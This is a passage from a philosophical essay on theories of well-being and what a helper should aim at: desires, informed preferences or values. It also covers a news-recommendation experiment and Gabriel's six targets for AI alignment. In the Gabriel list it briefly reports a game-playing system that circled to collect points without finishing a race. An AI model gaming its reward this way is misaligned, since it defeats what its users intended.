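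Critics doubt that a fully informed self is possible. She would have to know what each of two lives is like to live before she could say which she prefers. Sobel credits the objection to David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and his own earlier work. They argue that nobody can appreciate such different lives at once, because appreciating one interferes with appreciating another. Suppose that at eighteen Rosa could have joined a closed religious order or travelled the world. Part of being a nun in that order is not knowing what the other life is like, so an informed self who remembers both can't quite know what it is to be the nun. If she tries the lives one after another, the sequence may affect her verdict. A quiet convent might seem dull after ten years of travel and a relief after ten years of war. Velleman also argued that the same facts can be presented vividly in more than one way,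 and that a person's reaction may depend on the presentation.

Even if the informed self did reach a verdict, it isn't clear why the actual person should care. Fanciullo notes that someone's perfectly rational self may have quite different interests, so satisfying its preferences would leave the actual person indifferent or even deeply upset. Railton's own version of the resonance constraint doesn't rule this out, since it requires only that a person's good would attract him if he were rational and aware. Yet the actual Rosa, not her informed self, has to live in the flat. Fanciullo also points out that self-sacrifice is a problem here too, because a perfectly rational person may still choose to be worse off for someone else's sake.

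Railton's theory has a partial answer to the charge of alienation, because the informed self must consider what she would want for someone with Rosa's actual tastes and limits. If opera would bore Rosa, the informed self has a reason not to wish it on her, however much she has come to love it herself. This helps as long as the informed self still cares about what Rosa is like, but less so if gaining so much knowledge has changed her concerns as well as her tastes.

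Other subjectivists don't require anyone to imagine both lives at once. Sobel reports that Heathwood and Lin think we can add up the satisfied and frustrated desires in each life separately and then compare the totals. But then we are no longer asking which life the person would prefer, and the problem of the billionaire's pill returns. Sobel thinks the two camps still agree on the important point, that the attitudes that count must be based on accurate information about their objects.

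That more modest requirement is enough for most of what helpers do. Rosa's brother wants to know which of two flats she would choose if she knew about the bus journey, the damp and the noise, and he can often find out by telling her. The objection about the single viewpoint becomes serious when the decision would change her, as emigrating or having another child might. A better-informed Rosa would then be partly a different person, and her brother would have to decide whose preference to follow.

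### An experiment with ideal preferences

Researchers can ask people what they would ideally want, even though they can't interview a fully informed version of them. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues did this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models to predict a person's actual and ideal preferences for ten of the articles from that person's responses to the other 42.

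In the preregistered main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 posts. Each then got a recommendation for one of the remaining ten articles. Some got the article that the model predicted they would actually most want to read, others got the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a control group got one picked at random. Participants could accept the recommendation or opt for a random article from the ten. Whatever they chose, they all then read the recommended article, so that the researchers could compare reactions from everyone, including people who had not been keen to read it.

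The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions differed. Of those who got the recommendation based on actual preferences, 52 per cent chose to read it, compared with 40 per cent of those who got the one based on ideal preferences. The first group also enjoyed the article more (4.02 to 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But the second group felt more strongly that reading it had made them better off (3.91 to 3.20) and that their time had been well spent (4.26 to 3.87). They were also willing to pay more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to pick personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to pick a scandal about the paternity of a celebrity or someone else.

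The result is good evidence that a helper who goes by clicks will miss something people say they care about, but much weaker evidence about their well-being. Participants read one article and answered questions straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether those who read the finance tips saved any money. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions may, for that reason, both call the article ideal and say that it did her good. Even participants who got the ideal recommendation rated themselves, on average, just below the middle of the scale for being better off. A defender of the attraction theory could also cite the enjoyment scores to argue that the people who read about the scandal were doing better while they read.

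The researchers asked people what they would like to want without first telling them anything new about the articles, so the ideal preferences in this experiment also weren't informed ones. They note that requiring everyone to read the recommended article was unlike normal life, although their significant results didn't depend on whether a participant had chosen to read it.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) address some of the same questions in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, but their study isn't a replication. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They had excluded four people who showed no such gap, so the study can't show how common it is. The participants then put together a news feed for an imaginary person. Compared with a feed designed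 to maximise engagement, theirs contained better sources, and they judged it more satisfying. They also included what they thought would entertain or interest the person. A helper's task is similar, except that a real person can object to the result.

### What a machine might follow

Recommendation software acts for its users in a narrow way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks more generally what an AI system should follow when it acts for one person, and finds a problem with each of six answers.

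1. *Instructions.* The system does what the person tells it to do. It may then take her too literally, like the god who granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched should turn to gold. In a boat-racing game, a system trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
2. *Expressed intentions.* The system does what she means. To work out what she means, it may need to understand her preferences and values anyway. It may also have to act when she has given no direction, and what she intends may be misinformed, irrational or harmful.
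3. *Revealed preferences.* The system does what her behaviour suggests she prefers. But many different sets of aims fit the same behaviour, as with Rosa's taxis, and everyday behaviour reveals little about emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and learn to expect little when they have had little.
4. *Informed preferences.* The system does what she would want if she were rational and informed. Someone then has to decide how to correct the preferences she shows. And as Hume held, a person can be perfectly informed and good at reasoning about means, and still want to harm herself or others.
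5. *Interests.* The system does what is objectively best for her. Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely about the core of this, including health, security and relationships. But stealing might be in her interest, and she isn't entitled to steal.
6. *Values.* The system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. This is the option Gabriel favours, but he sees two difficulties, which are to say what the values are and who has the right to choose them.

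If Rosa's behaviour is a bad guide to her good, revealed preferences are a poor target for anyone acting for her. The objection about stealing is different because it limits how a helper may pursue her interests without making them a poor target. Any helper, whether her brother or a machine, has to respect what is owed to other people.

Later work suggests that these distinctions are easy to lose in practice. Kim and colleagues treat what users say they want as a stand-in for what they would choose after careful thought, and link it to informed desires, interests and values all at once. Gabriel separated these because they can conflict, and a quick answer to a survey may match none of them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, find a similar problem in a common way of training chatbots, in which people pick the better of two answers. A pick doesn't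 show whether it came from a moral commitment or a passing liking for the style, and the training treats the two alike. They also analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant citing sources, some meant following experts, and some meant offering unpopular views. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they probably reflect people's first thoughts more than their considered views.

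Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that recommendation systems lack a coherent normative foundation. They are responding to the usual defence that these systems benefit users by estimating and satisfying their preferences. Other writers would have AI systems aim to meet standards suited to their roles instead of satisfying preferences.

Gabriel also uses "values" in his sixth option in a narrower sense than what matters for Rosa. He means beliefs about what is good or right and what ought to be promoted. Rosa can value being an attentive mother without thinking that anyone else should be a mother. Her bank statements only partly show this value, which didn't decide how she ranked the flats.

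## Aiming at what the person values

Rosa values being an attentive mother, though on a bad afternoon she may want a cigarette more. But she plans her week around her daughter and judges how her life is going partly by how she is doing as a mother. Cigarettes have no such place in her life, and if the shop has run out, she is annoyed until she finds another shop.

A brother who aims at her values therefore uses her own standard for judging how she is doing. Whether that makes values the right target depends partly on what valuing is, which philosophers dispute.

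### What valuing adds to wanting

The usual example is an addicted smoker. Raibley imagines asking her whether she values smoking. She will probably say no, because she badly wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. She is right on all the main accounts of valuing, so a harder example is more useful. Suppose Rosa thinks that giving up smoking would be good, and good for her in particular, and she wishes she wanted to. But she has no desire to give up. She has never tried, she doesn't feel bad after a cigarette, and giving up never crosses her mind when she thinks about how her life is going. Does Rosa value giving up?

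The philosopher Gary Watson held that to value something is to judge it good or worthwhile. On that view, Rosa does value giving up. David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. Rosa wants to want to give up, so she values giving up on his view too.

Raibley sets out familiar objections to both. Someone can value finishing a marathon, or seeing a certain musician in concert, without any view about whether these things are objectively worthwhile. The judgment isn't enough either. A man who represses his homosexuality may judge sex with women to be good and worthwhile but have no desire for it, and we wouldn't say that he values it. Lewis's view has the problem that desires can go up another level. Rosa might wish that she wanted to give up, but be tired of this wish and want to stop having it. It isn't clear why her values should be found at the second level and not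 the third.

Samuel Scheffler and Valerie Tiberius both treat valuing as a combination of attitudes. For Scheffler, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being prone to various emotions about it, regarding those emotions as fitting, and treating it as a source of reasons to act. Tiberius adds that the person takes it to bear on how her life is going. Rosa believes that giving up smoking is valuable but has almost none of the other attitudes, so on these accounts she doesn't value it, or values it only very incompletely. That seems right, since if her brother threw away her cigarettes and said he was serving her values, she could fairly object that he was acting only on her opinion about smoking.

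On Dale Dorsey's view, as Kelley (2021) describes it in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, valuing something requires only believing that it is good for oneself, and whatever a person values in this way is good for her. The belief has to pass two tests. First, it must survive when the person makes her beliefs about her own good coherent. Someone who thinks that being a philosopher is good for her, but that doing what philosophers do all day isn't, will have to give up one of those beliefs. Second, it must survive full consideration of what the thing is like. Her belief that being a philosopher is good for her would fail this test if she held it only because she expected fame and fortune. Rosa's belief about smoking would probably pass both tests, so on Dorsey's view she does value giving up, however little she feels about it.

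Raibley's own account is closer to Tiberius's. On this account, to value something, a person must have some positive attitude towards it, such as wanting, enjoying, liking or loving it, and must stably identify with that attitude. Typically, the attitude doesn't feel alien to her, she approves of it wholeheartedly, and she treats it as justifying what she does. Rosa's love of spending time with her daughter meets all these conditions. She has no positive attitude towards giving up smoking, though she wishes she had one.

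This account handles cases that caused trouble for the desire theory. Nobody consistently takes a momentary longing for ketchup to represent who they are, so the ketchup does the diner little good, however intense the longing. The addict who wishes she weren't hooked doesn't identify with her morning craving, so satisfying it isn't good for her in itself. But Raibley concedes in a footnote that a more sophisticated drug could make her identify with the craving, and that daily injections might then benefit her. He thinks any theory based on a person's attitudes has to accept something similar. The billionaire who wants to move you to another city would only need a pill that also made you identify with the desire to move. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, points out that people's values are harder to manipulate than their desires, which should make such cases rarer but no less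 of a problem for the theory.

### Fulfilling values and flourishing as an agent

The value fulfilment theory, as Tiberius states it in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she pursues and fulfils her values. These values must suit her emotionally, be achievable together, and be ones she sees as making her life go well. Fulfilling a value means succeeding by its standards while still thinking those standards matter. So Rosa would not be doing well in this respect if she got to every school concert but had stopped caring about her daughter, or if she cared a great deal but was deluded about how attentive she was.

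The best life for a person is the one with the most value fulfilment she can get, given her personality and surroundings. This doesn't necessarily require pursuing her most important value at any cost. Tiberius gives the example of Bob, who mainly values work and family and never has enough time for both. If he gave up his family for his job, he would probably work less well after a while, and his health and enjoyment would suffer too. He may get more fulfilment overall by doing moderately well at each.

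There usually isn't one best life either. A young person might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, though the options look different for someone who has practised law for twenty years. Because values are broad and people can fit them together in several ways, Tiberius thinks we can't rank lives by small gains and losses. That makes her theory less exact than the desire theory, which would let Rosa's brother at least claim to calculate how good an afternoon would be for her. On Tiberius's theory, he has to ask three looser questions: what Rosa's core values are, how well she is doing by them, and whether continuing as she is will lead to a life with plenty of fulfilment.

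Those questions can change his view of the flats. The expensive one is near the school, but suppose Rosa could afford it after her recovery only by working evening shifts. She might then see less of her daughter than if she had chosen the cheap flat and taken the bus. He would miss this if he matched each flat to the value it seems to serve.

In Raibley's related theory, an agent is someone who runs her life by her own values. A flourishing agent has values, realises them through her own activity, and has the health, good spirits and abilities that make her likely to keep succeeding if circumstances change. A person is doing well to the degree that she resembles such an agent. On this view, physical health and a reasonable amount of happiness are parts of flourishing, so they are good for a person directly as well as useful for getting other things.

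The requirement of activity affects how someone can help. Rosa's brother could take her daughter to school, help with her homework and sit through the concerts himself. Rosa would be glad that the girl was well looked after, but he wouldn't have made Rosa an attentive mother. To do that, he has to leave some of this for her to do, perhaps by doing the washing-up so that she can spend her good hour helping with the homework.

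Tiberius and Raibley have since combined their views in "Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good", a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*. The University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (April 2026) describes their proposal that the most essential part of well-being is having values and realising them through one's own agency. On this view, a person's values are things she cares about without inner conflict, so that her motivations, judgments and feelings are aligned. Raibley gives the example of someone who could spend money at a casino, on a status symbol or on a family holiday. He argues that on traditional theories such as hedonism or preference satisfaction, all three could be equally good for her. A defender of those theories might answer that the casino usually leads to less pleasure and more frustration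 later, much as Heathwood said of drinking from the polluted river.

### The argument from the person's own point of view

Tiberius's case for focusing on values suggests an argument about what a helper should do:

1. A helper should serve the person's good as the person can recognise it.
2. People judge their lives by their values more than by their desires.
3. So a helper should serve the person's values.

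The appeal to what a person can recognise goes back to the worry about alienation. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tiberius holds in her 2018 book that nothing is good for a person unless that person can see it as good. But "recognise" could mean two things. It could mean that the thing must be able to engage the person, which is roughly the resonance constraint, and a cigarette easily meets that condition for Rosa. Or it could mean, more strictly, that the person must be able to judge the thing good or worth caring about. The argument favours values over desires only if "recognise" has this stricter meaning.

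As Kelley reports it, Dorsey defends the stricter meaning with the example of a recovering addict who wants a drug but doesn't value taking it. Telling him that the drug is good for him would give him an alienating picture of his own good, because taking it goes against his values. This is persuasive when someone is fighting a desire, but less so when there is no conflict. Rosa likes tea and has never asked herself whether it matters to her life, but a cup of it still does her good. The requirement also has to cover things she could come to recognise later, or her brother could never benefit her by introducing her to anything new.

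The claim that people judge their lives by their values is hard to deny on Tiberius's account, but also less informative, because part of what she means by valuing something is taking it to bear on how one's life goes. As a claim about psychology, it is at least plausible. The *Notre Dame* review quotes her observation that people identify themselves by their values more readily than by their desires. However, some people seldom take stock of their lives.

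The standard a person judges by is also different from the verdict she reaches. Raibley describes someone who values eating well. He is satisfied with his meals after thinking about the good markets in his city, and less satisfied after watching a television programme about Mediterranean cooking, though his meals haven't changed. People who are generally successful and happy can also get "down on themselves" and judge their lives too harshly. After three months in bed, Rosa may say that she has been a hopeless mother, even though her daughter has had her attention every afternoon. Her brother should use Rosa's standard for what makes a good mother, but he needn't accept her verdict on herself.

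Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that values are all a helper should serve. In *Quelle pro-attitude pour le subjectivisme à propos du bien-être ?*, Lemaire (2022) asks which attitude subjectivists about well-being should choose. He points out that banging your head on a kitchen cupboard is bad for you while it hurts, although it has nothing to do with who you are. Raibley similarly concedes that if two people achieve the same amount by their own values, but one enjoys it and the other finds it a slog, the first has the better life. Tiberius can reply that nearly everyone values enjoyment and comfort, so serving a person's values would cover much of this.

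The argument is most convincing when a person's values and desires conflict and she sides with her values. It gives Rosa's brother a good reason to put her daughter before the cigarettes, but he can't use it to work out how much discomfort Rosa should put up with for her daughter's sake.

### Infants and nihilists

A newborn likes some things and dislikes others, but she has no opinion about what is good for her. The philosopher Eden Lin objects that on views like Dorsey's, where nothing can be good for a person unless she believes it is, nothing can be good for a newborn. The obvious reply is that the theory covers only adults, and that something else, such as pleasure, makes a baby's life go well. Lin answers with a baby whose life is full of pleasure, and who becomes able to think about her own good before she thinks that anything is good for her. The adult theory now applies to her and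 implies that her well-being drops to zero, though she is enjoying herself as much as she did the day before.

Dorsey replies that acquiring this ability makes her a different kind of being, so what is good for her must now relate to her in a different way. Kelley's own cases avoid that reply because they concern adults who have the ability and use it. Felicity, a philosophy professor, became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She marries happily, loves her children, publishes widely, becomes an expert pianist, and dies painlessly at eighty-five with her family around her. Mallory accepted the same arguments. Her captors then torture her every day in a secret prison until she dies.

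Neither woman believes that anything is good or bad for her. Dorsey's theory therefore implies that nothing in Felicity's later life benefits her, that nothing in Mallory's harms her, and that neither is better off than the other. These results are a problem for a theory of well-being and a bigger problem for a helper, who shouldn't have to find out what Mallory thinks about the metaphysics of value before trying to stop the torture.

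Accounts that define valuing in terms of emotion and motivation handle Felicity's case better. She loves her family, identifies with that love and acts on it, and Raibley's account doesn't require her to believe that her family is good for her. Tiberius's theory has more difficulty because it requires a person to see her values as making her life go well, and Felicity denies that anything does.

Newborns remain a problem for both. Raibley suggests we judge how a child is doing by how well equipped she is to become a flourishing agent as an adult. But a baby with only a week to live will never become one, and it is still good for her to be warm and fed.

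To solve the problem, Lemaire proposes that someone values a thing if she is disposed to feel emotions or pleasure about it and to be motivated by it, even if she makes no judgment about it. A newborn can then value milk and being held. But Rosa also takes pleasure in cigarettes and goes out of her way to get them, so she would count as valuing smoking. This account covers babies by giving up the contrast between valuing and craving, which was the reason for turning to values. It seems better to admit that some things are good for people whether or not they value them. A babysitter can go by what comforts a two-year-old, and people still need comfort after they acquire values.

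### The person to whom nothing matters

Tiberius says that life is going badly for a depressed person who "finds no value in anything". The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how Tiberius's theory allows this, since the person has no values to frustrate and doesn't care about lacking them. The reviewer suggests that the person's life may be going badly because people have an emotional need to care about something, and this person's need is unmet. But then emotional fulfilment would matter to well-being in its own right, apart from values.

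In many cases a helper can reply that the person still has the values. Raibley allows that a person's identification with an attitude can fade or even vanish for a time and still be stable. If Rosa has loved her daughter for eight years but feels nothing for her this month, her brother has good reason to keep treating motherhood as one of her values.

That reply won't work for someone who has never valued anything, or who has stopped for good. Raibley can still say that her life is going badly, because he counts having values and being in reasonable spirits as parts of flourishing. If a person's desires are so jumbled that she has none she can wholeheartedly endorse, he says that for her own good "she should get some". This seems right as advice to a friend. But a friend who tries to help her care about something isn't serving her values, since she has none yet, and she may not see his help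 as good for her. He can appeal to her own point of view only if the one she would have after recovering counts as hers.

### Giving everything to a cause

In an example from Tiberius, Dahlia devotes all her time and money to fighting climate change and gives up the other things she values. She seems to have sacrificed her own good to a cause. That is hard to explain if her good consists in fulfilling her values, because fighting climate change is what she values most. The example of the last slice of pizza raised a similar difficulty for the desire theory.

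Tiberius agrees that a theory of well-being shouldn't make moral sacrifice impossible by definition. She argues that Dahlia gives up fulfilment over her life as a whole for what she "values most at the moment". The reviewer doubts that this works. Self-sacrifice means knowingly making yourself worse off, and not out of weakness of will, for something you consider more important. But on Tiberius's theory, what is best for Dahlia already takes account of everything she values and how much it matters to her. Acting against her interest would mean ignoring some of those values, which would be irrational, and people who sacrifice themselves aren't usually being irrational. Dahlia might also be unable to live with herself if she did anything else, in which case the campaign may give her the most fulfilling life she could have had.

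The reviewer is right that comparing the present with the long term isn't enough. Raibley gives a better answer when he discusses a parent who values her child's education and takes a second job to pay for a private school. Taking the job is a sacrifice if it makes her less like a flourishing agent, either because it crowds out things she cares about more or because it damages her health or happiness. By the same reasoning, Dahlia could succeed in everything she set out to do and still be worse off if the campaign left her ill and miserable. If she thrived on it, she would have made no sacrifice, which also seems correct. But this answer works so well because health and happiness count directly in Raibley's theory, whether or not the person values them.

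Another approach separates a person's good from her values altogether. According to *An Analysis of Prudential Value*, something is good for you if it adds to the appeal or desirability of being in your position. Dahlia could then think her cause was worth everything she gave to it and still admit that being in her position isn't appealing.

Suppose she asks a friend to help her sell her house to pay for the campaign. If he is aiming at what she values, he should find her an estate agent. If he is aiming at her good, he has a reason to hesitate and to tell her why. He may still help her, but out of respect for her decision and not because he thinks it will benefit her.

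### When desire is wiser than judgment

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), discusses people who do better by acting against their considered judgment. One is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is doing wrong, because everyone around him has taught him that Jim is someone's property. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he can't bring himself to do it. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit for this, because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being despite his own moral beliefs. A friend who helped Huck act on those beliefs would have been helping him turn Jim in.

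Huck's case is about what is right, but another of Arpaly's cases is about a person's own good. Emily has always thought that she should do a doctorate in chemistry. When she starts one, she becomes restless and sad. The research doesn't use her talents, and she doesn't enjoy the company of the kind of people who are happy there. She doesn't see that these are reasons to leave. One day she quits on impulse, feeling relieved and calling herself lazy. She understands why quitting was right only years later.

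If valuing were just judging something good, as Watson held, Emily would have valued her doctorate, and a helper who aimed at her values would have urged her to stay. Dorsey can avoid this conclusion by saying that her belief in the doctorate would not have survived full consideration of what it was like. He has more trouble with Lemaire's example of a woman who lives among people violently hostile to homosexuality and has come to reject her own. She believes that relationships with women would be bad for her, and she might go on believing it however long she thought about it. Lemaire argues that such a relationship would be good for her in one way, because it would satisfy a real desire, and bad in another, because she would be at odds with herself. If her belief did survive full consideration, Dorsey's theory would miss the way in which the relationship would be good for her.

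Tiberius and Raibley hold that a considered judgment isn't a fully suitable value unless it fits the person's feelings. Tiberius requires values to suit a person's desires and emotions, and Emily's doctorate doesn't suit hers. Raibley, answering Arpaly, says that a person's attitudes are a correct guide to her good only when they are wholehearted. Attitudes are wholehearted when they fit her urges and wants and she doesn't reject them on reflection, and Emily is not wholehearted about chemistry.

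This shows why a friend needn't urge her to stay, but it doesn't make leaving one of her values. She isn't wholehearted about leaving either, since she thinks it would be lazy. To help her while she was still enrolled, a friend would have had to go by her unused talents, the company she was missing and her unhappiness. These are evidence of what she could come to value, probably better evidence than anything she would have said about chemistry. He could have asked what she would do next year if nobody would think her lazy for it.

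## How the standards attached to values bear on what is good for someone

Emily knew how to get a doctorate in chemistry, but she was wrong to think that she should get one. Philosophers call this an error about ends rather than means, and a helper who can't recognise such errors will sometimes help someone get the wrong thing. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius thinks values have an advantage here because they are "held to standards in ways that desires or pleasures are not". Whether she is right depends on which standards she means.

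### Living up to a value and having the right one

To judge how Rosa is doing as a mother, her brother needs a standard of success, which defines what counts as living up to a value she already has. He might ask whether she listens to her daughter and keeps promises to her. To judge whether it is appropriate for Rosa to value being an attentive mother at all, he needs a standard of appropriateness. Someone can meet either standard without meeting the other. Even if Emily had written an excellent thesis, chemistry would still have been wrong for her.

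Only standards of appropriateness could set values apart from desires, because desires have standards of success too. Rosa's desire for a cigarette is satisfied if she smokes one, but not if her brother fools her with a convincing fake. "Values, like desires," Tiberius herself writes, bring standards of success with them, and in both cases a person can be wrong about whether she has met them.

This is easy to miss because she also uses "appropriately" when she explains success. She says there are appropriate and inappropriate ways of responding to the things we value. She cites Elizabeth Anderson, who argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* that different goods should be valued in different ways. For instance, we should love or respect people, but it is fine merely to use a hammer. A man who values his friend only for the friend's holiday house is failing at friendship, but that doesn't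 make friendship the wrong thing for him to value.

Standards of success still matter a great deal to a helper, because people can often change them without giving up the value. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, Tiberius compares someone who thinks valuing music means playing an instrument at a high level with someone who thinks it means appreciating other people's performances. If the player loses the ability to play that well, she might do better to change her standard than to give up on music. Similarly, if Rosa thinks attentive mothers do the school run, she has failed by that standard for three months. Her brother could suggest that hearing about her daughter's day every afternoon also counts as being attentive.

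He could abuse this. If he persuaded Rosa that an attentive mother only needs to send a text message once a week, she would meet her new standard immediately, and he would have much the same power over her well-being as the billionaire with his pill. Anderson's point helps here because what counts as attention depends partly on what an eight-year-old needs, so Rosa can't set the standard wherever she likes. The limits are looser for people who value music.

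### The argument from error

Tiberius's case for values can be set out in four steps:

1. Judgments about what is good for a person must allow that she can be mistaken about what to aim at.
2. Desires answer to no standard that could make them mistaken.
3. Values do answer to such a standard.
4. So values suit judgments about a person's good better than desires do.

She claims only that this gives values "a leg up" and admits in a note that more needs to be said. All three premises are open to dispute.

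Tiberius argues that we need to allow for people being mistaken about their ends. She points out that parents try to give their children the right desires, so that they will want to be productive, decent people, and asks where the standards for "right" come from if well-being is just getting what one wants. But parents may want decent children for everyone else's sake, or for moral reasons. Emily is a better example because only her own good is at stake.

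Actualists about desire deny that we need to allow for such errors. *The problems of defective desires, dead sea apples, and intrinsically quirky desires* defends the view that a person's actual desires determine how well her life goes, even when those desires seem bizarre or repugnant. Actualists can still say that people make mistakes, as the man beside the polluted river did, but only about facts and consequences. They can fairly say that Emily was wrong about what life in a laboratory would be like and how many of her other desires it would frustrate. Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, only conjectures that people's attitudes can be defective for their own good, and he would give up the conjecture if no subjectivist theory could make sense of it.

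The claim that desires can't be mistaken is also doubtful. Many philosophers hold that to want something is to see it as good in some way. McCormack, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, starts from the observation that someone who wants a thing often seems to know, immediately and conclusively, that there is a reason to bring it about. If wanting involves an impression like that, the impression could be false, just as a straight stick can look bent in water. Rosa's craving would be mistaken if there were nothing good about the cigarette.

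At least one desire theorist, Bruckner, holds desires to a standard. On his view, which Lin criticised, a wish to collect dryer lint or copy out *War and Peace* by hand doesn't count towards a person's well-being if she can't say what is desirable about it.

Tiberius can reply that we expect people to have reasons for what they value. If Rosa says she "just does" want tea, her brother will accept that, but he will probably think she is avoiding the question if she says the same about why she values her work. The difference is real but not sharp, since people also ask for reasons for some desires, such as wanting forty pairs of shoes.

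The claim that values are subject to a standard seems the safest of the three, but it is ambiguous. When we ask for reasons to value something, we are usually asking whether it deserves to be valued. Philosophers call an attitude fitting when its object merits it, as the admirable merits admiration. In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason distinguishes whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is good for the person to have it. *Fittingness and Well-Being* objects to Teresa Bruno-Niño's arguments that fitting emotions are good for the people who feel them.

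The same distinction applies to values. The climate deserves Dahlia's devotion, but that devotion may still ruin her. A third-division football club deserves very little devotion, but a man who has followed his for forty years with the same friends may be much better off for it. We ask people to justify their values, which shows that values are subject to a standard of merit, but the argument needs a standard of what suits the person. Pål-Wallin's view in *Affective Engagement* would bring the two standards closer, because he holds that whether an emotion is fitting depends on everything the particular person cares about. But then merit no longer provides an independent check on what that person cares about.

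Even if all three premises were true, they would favour values only if desire theories had no other way to find errors. But these theories can criticise a desire for the harm it does in the long run, as Tiberius grants in another note. That criticism still assumes that satisfying the desire is good in itself to some extent, and Tiberius wants to be able to question whether satisfying it does any good at all. Yet she also accepts that succeeding at an unsuitable value usually brings pleasure or a sense of accomplishment. A friend advising Emily would say much the same on either theory.

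The argument from error therefore gives values less of an advantage than it first seems to. The size of that advantage depends on where the standard of appropriateness comes from.

### Who sets the standard

On life-satisfaction theories, which are popular among social scientists, a person is well off to the extent that she is satisfied with her life. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that these theories are the same as the global desire theory, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole. He thinks that they are the only theories on which individuals decide what makes their lives go well, and that this kind of subjectivism is implausible. It leaves little room for people to be wrong about what to aim at. If Rosa were satisfied with a life organised around cigarettes, her brother could not say that she was aiming at the wrong thing.

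The standard may also come from outside the person. In *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, Badhwar holds that people with bad values can be happy, but that well-being requires happiness worth having. On hybrid theories, a thing is good for someone only if it is objectively valuable and she has a favourable attitude to it. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains that these theories are appealing because requiring objective value deals with defective desires, and requiring a favourable attitude keeps the person from being alienated from her own good.

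Shogenji objects that somebody still has to draw up the list of objective values. Philosophers who write in English tend to agree on friendship and knowledge, but they also tend to have similar backgrounds. He expects that a Zen monk would produce a very different list, one that strongly emphasizes non-attachment. Such disagreement should worry a helper who is about to apply his own list to someone else, even though it doesn't prove that no list is correct.

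Tiberius looks for the standard inside the person's own outlook. Her tests are the conditions that her theory places on values. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three: a value must fit the person's desires and emotions, the person must endorse it on reflection, and it must be possible to fulfil it together with the person's other values over time. If someone judged her marriage to be good but dreaded going home, that value would fail the first test.

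These tests are useful to a helper because other people can apply them. He can notice that someone's pursuit of money is crowding out everything else she cares about, or that she neglects her health although nearly all her plans depend on it. When he points this out, he isn't bringing in his own values.

### The grass-counter and the ascetic

The man who counts blades of grass is a problem for internal criticism, because the reviewer finds it hard to believe that such a life could go well for him, even if he values nothing else. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* suggests a reason: it is hard to see what anyone would want in counting grass.

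Suppose the man passes all three tests: he enjoys counting grass, approves of it when he thinks it over, and has no other values that it interferes with. Tiberius accepts that his life could then go well. She denies only that valuing what he does guarantees this. If he were lonely or secretly bored, or missed playing the piano, she could say that counting grass was wrong for him.

Oddly, the more things a person cares about, the more her values can conflict, and the easier they are to criticise. The grass-counter is safe from criticism because he cares about so little. A defender can answer that almost nobody is like him. Tiberius advises helpers to start from conservative assumptions about what people value, such as health, pleasure, comfort, security and close family ties. A friend who met a real grass-counter would have good reason to suspect that he valued some of these, and to ask him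 about them. If he turned out to be exactly as described, the friend would have to let him carry on counting grass or appeal to a standard outside his values.

The requirement that values suit a person's emotions raises a different problem. The reviewer asks about a strong-willed ascetic who judges that he should live without comfort or company, longs for both, and keeps to his rule anyway. Tiberius says that people do better at meeting their aims when their emotions, desires and judgments agree. If emotional fit matters only for that reason, the ascetic is no worse off for lacking it, because he meets his aims anyway. If his life is still going badly, unmet emotional needs are bad for him whatever he values. Raibley also says that theories of this kind have difficulty with values that don't suit a person's physical and emotional needs.

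Tiberius's later work with the psychologist Colin DeYoung suggests an answer. The theory Tiberius summarises in *Books & Papers* starts from the idea that people are goal-seeking organisms, and identifies well-being with fulfilling psychologically integrated values. In *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being* (2022), Tiberius and DeYoung argue that a goal-based theory can accommodate the idea that pain and nausea are bad for people, as long as it draws on psychology. If the ascetic's longing for company counts as one of his goals, his rule frustrates something he is already pursuing, which would explain why his life is going badly. But his good would then depend partly on goals he rejects, and not only on what he values in the full sense.

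### Bob's sixteen units

A value can suit someone's feelings, survive reflection and still do harm by taking up too much of his life. For example, suppose Bob, who is torn between work and family, has 16 units of effort to spend each week, and his fulfilment of each value is the square root of the effort he gives it.

| Effort on work | Effort on family | Fulfilment from work | Fulfilment from family | Total |
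|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |

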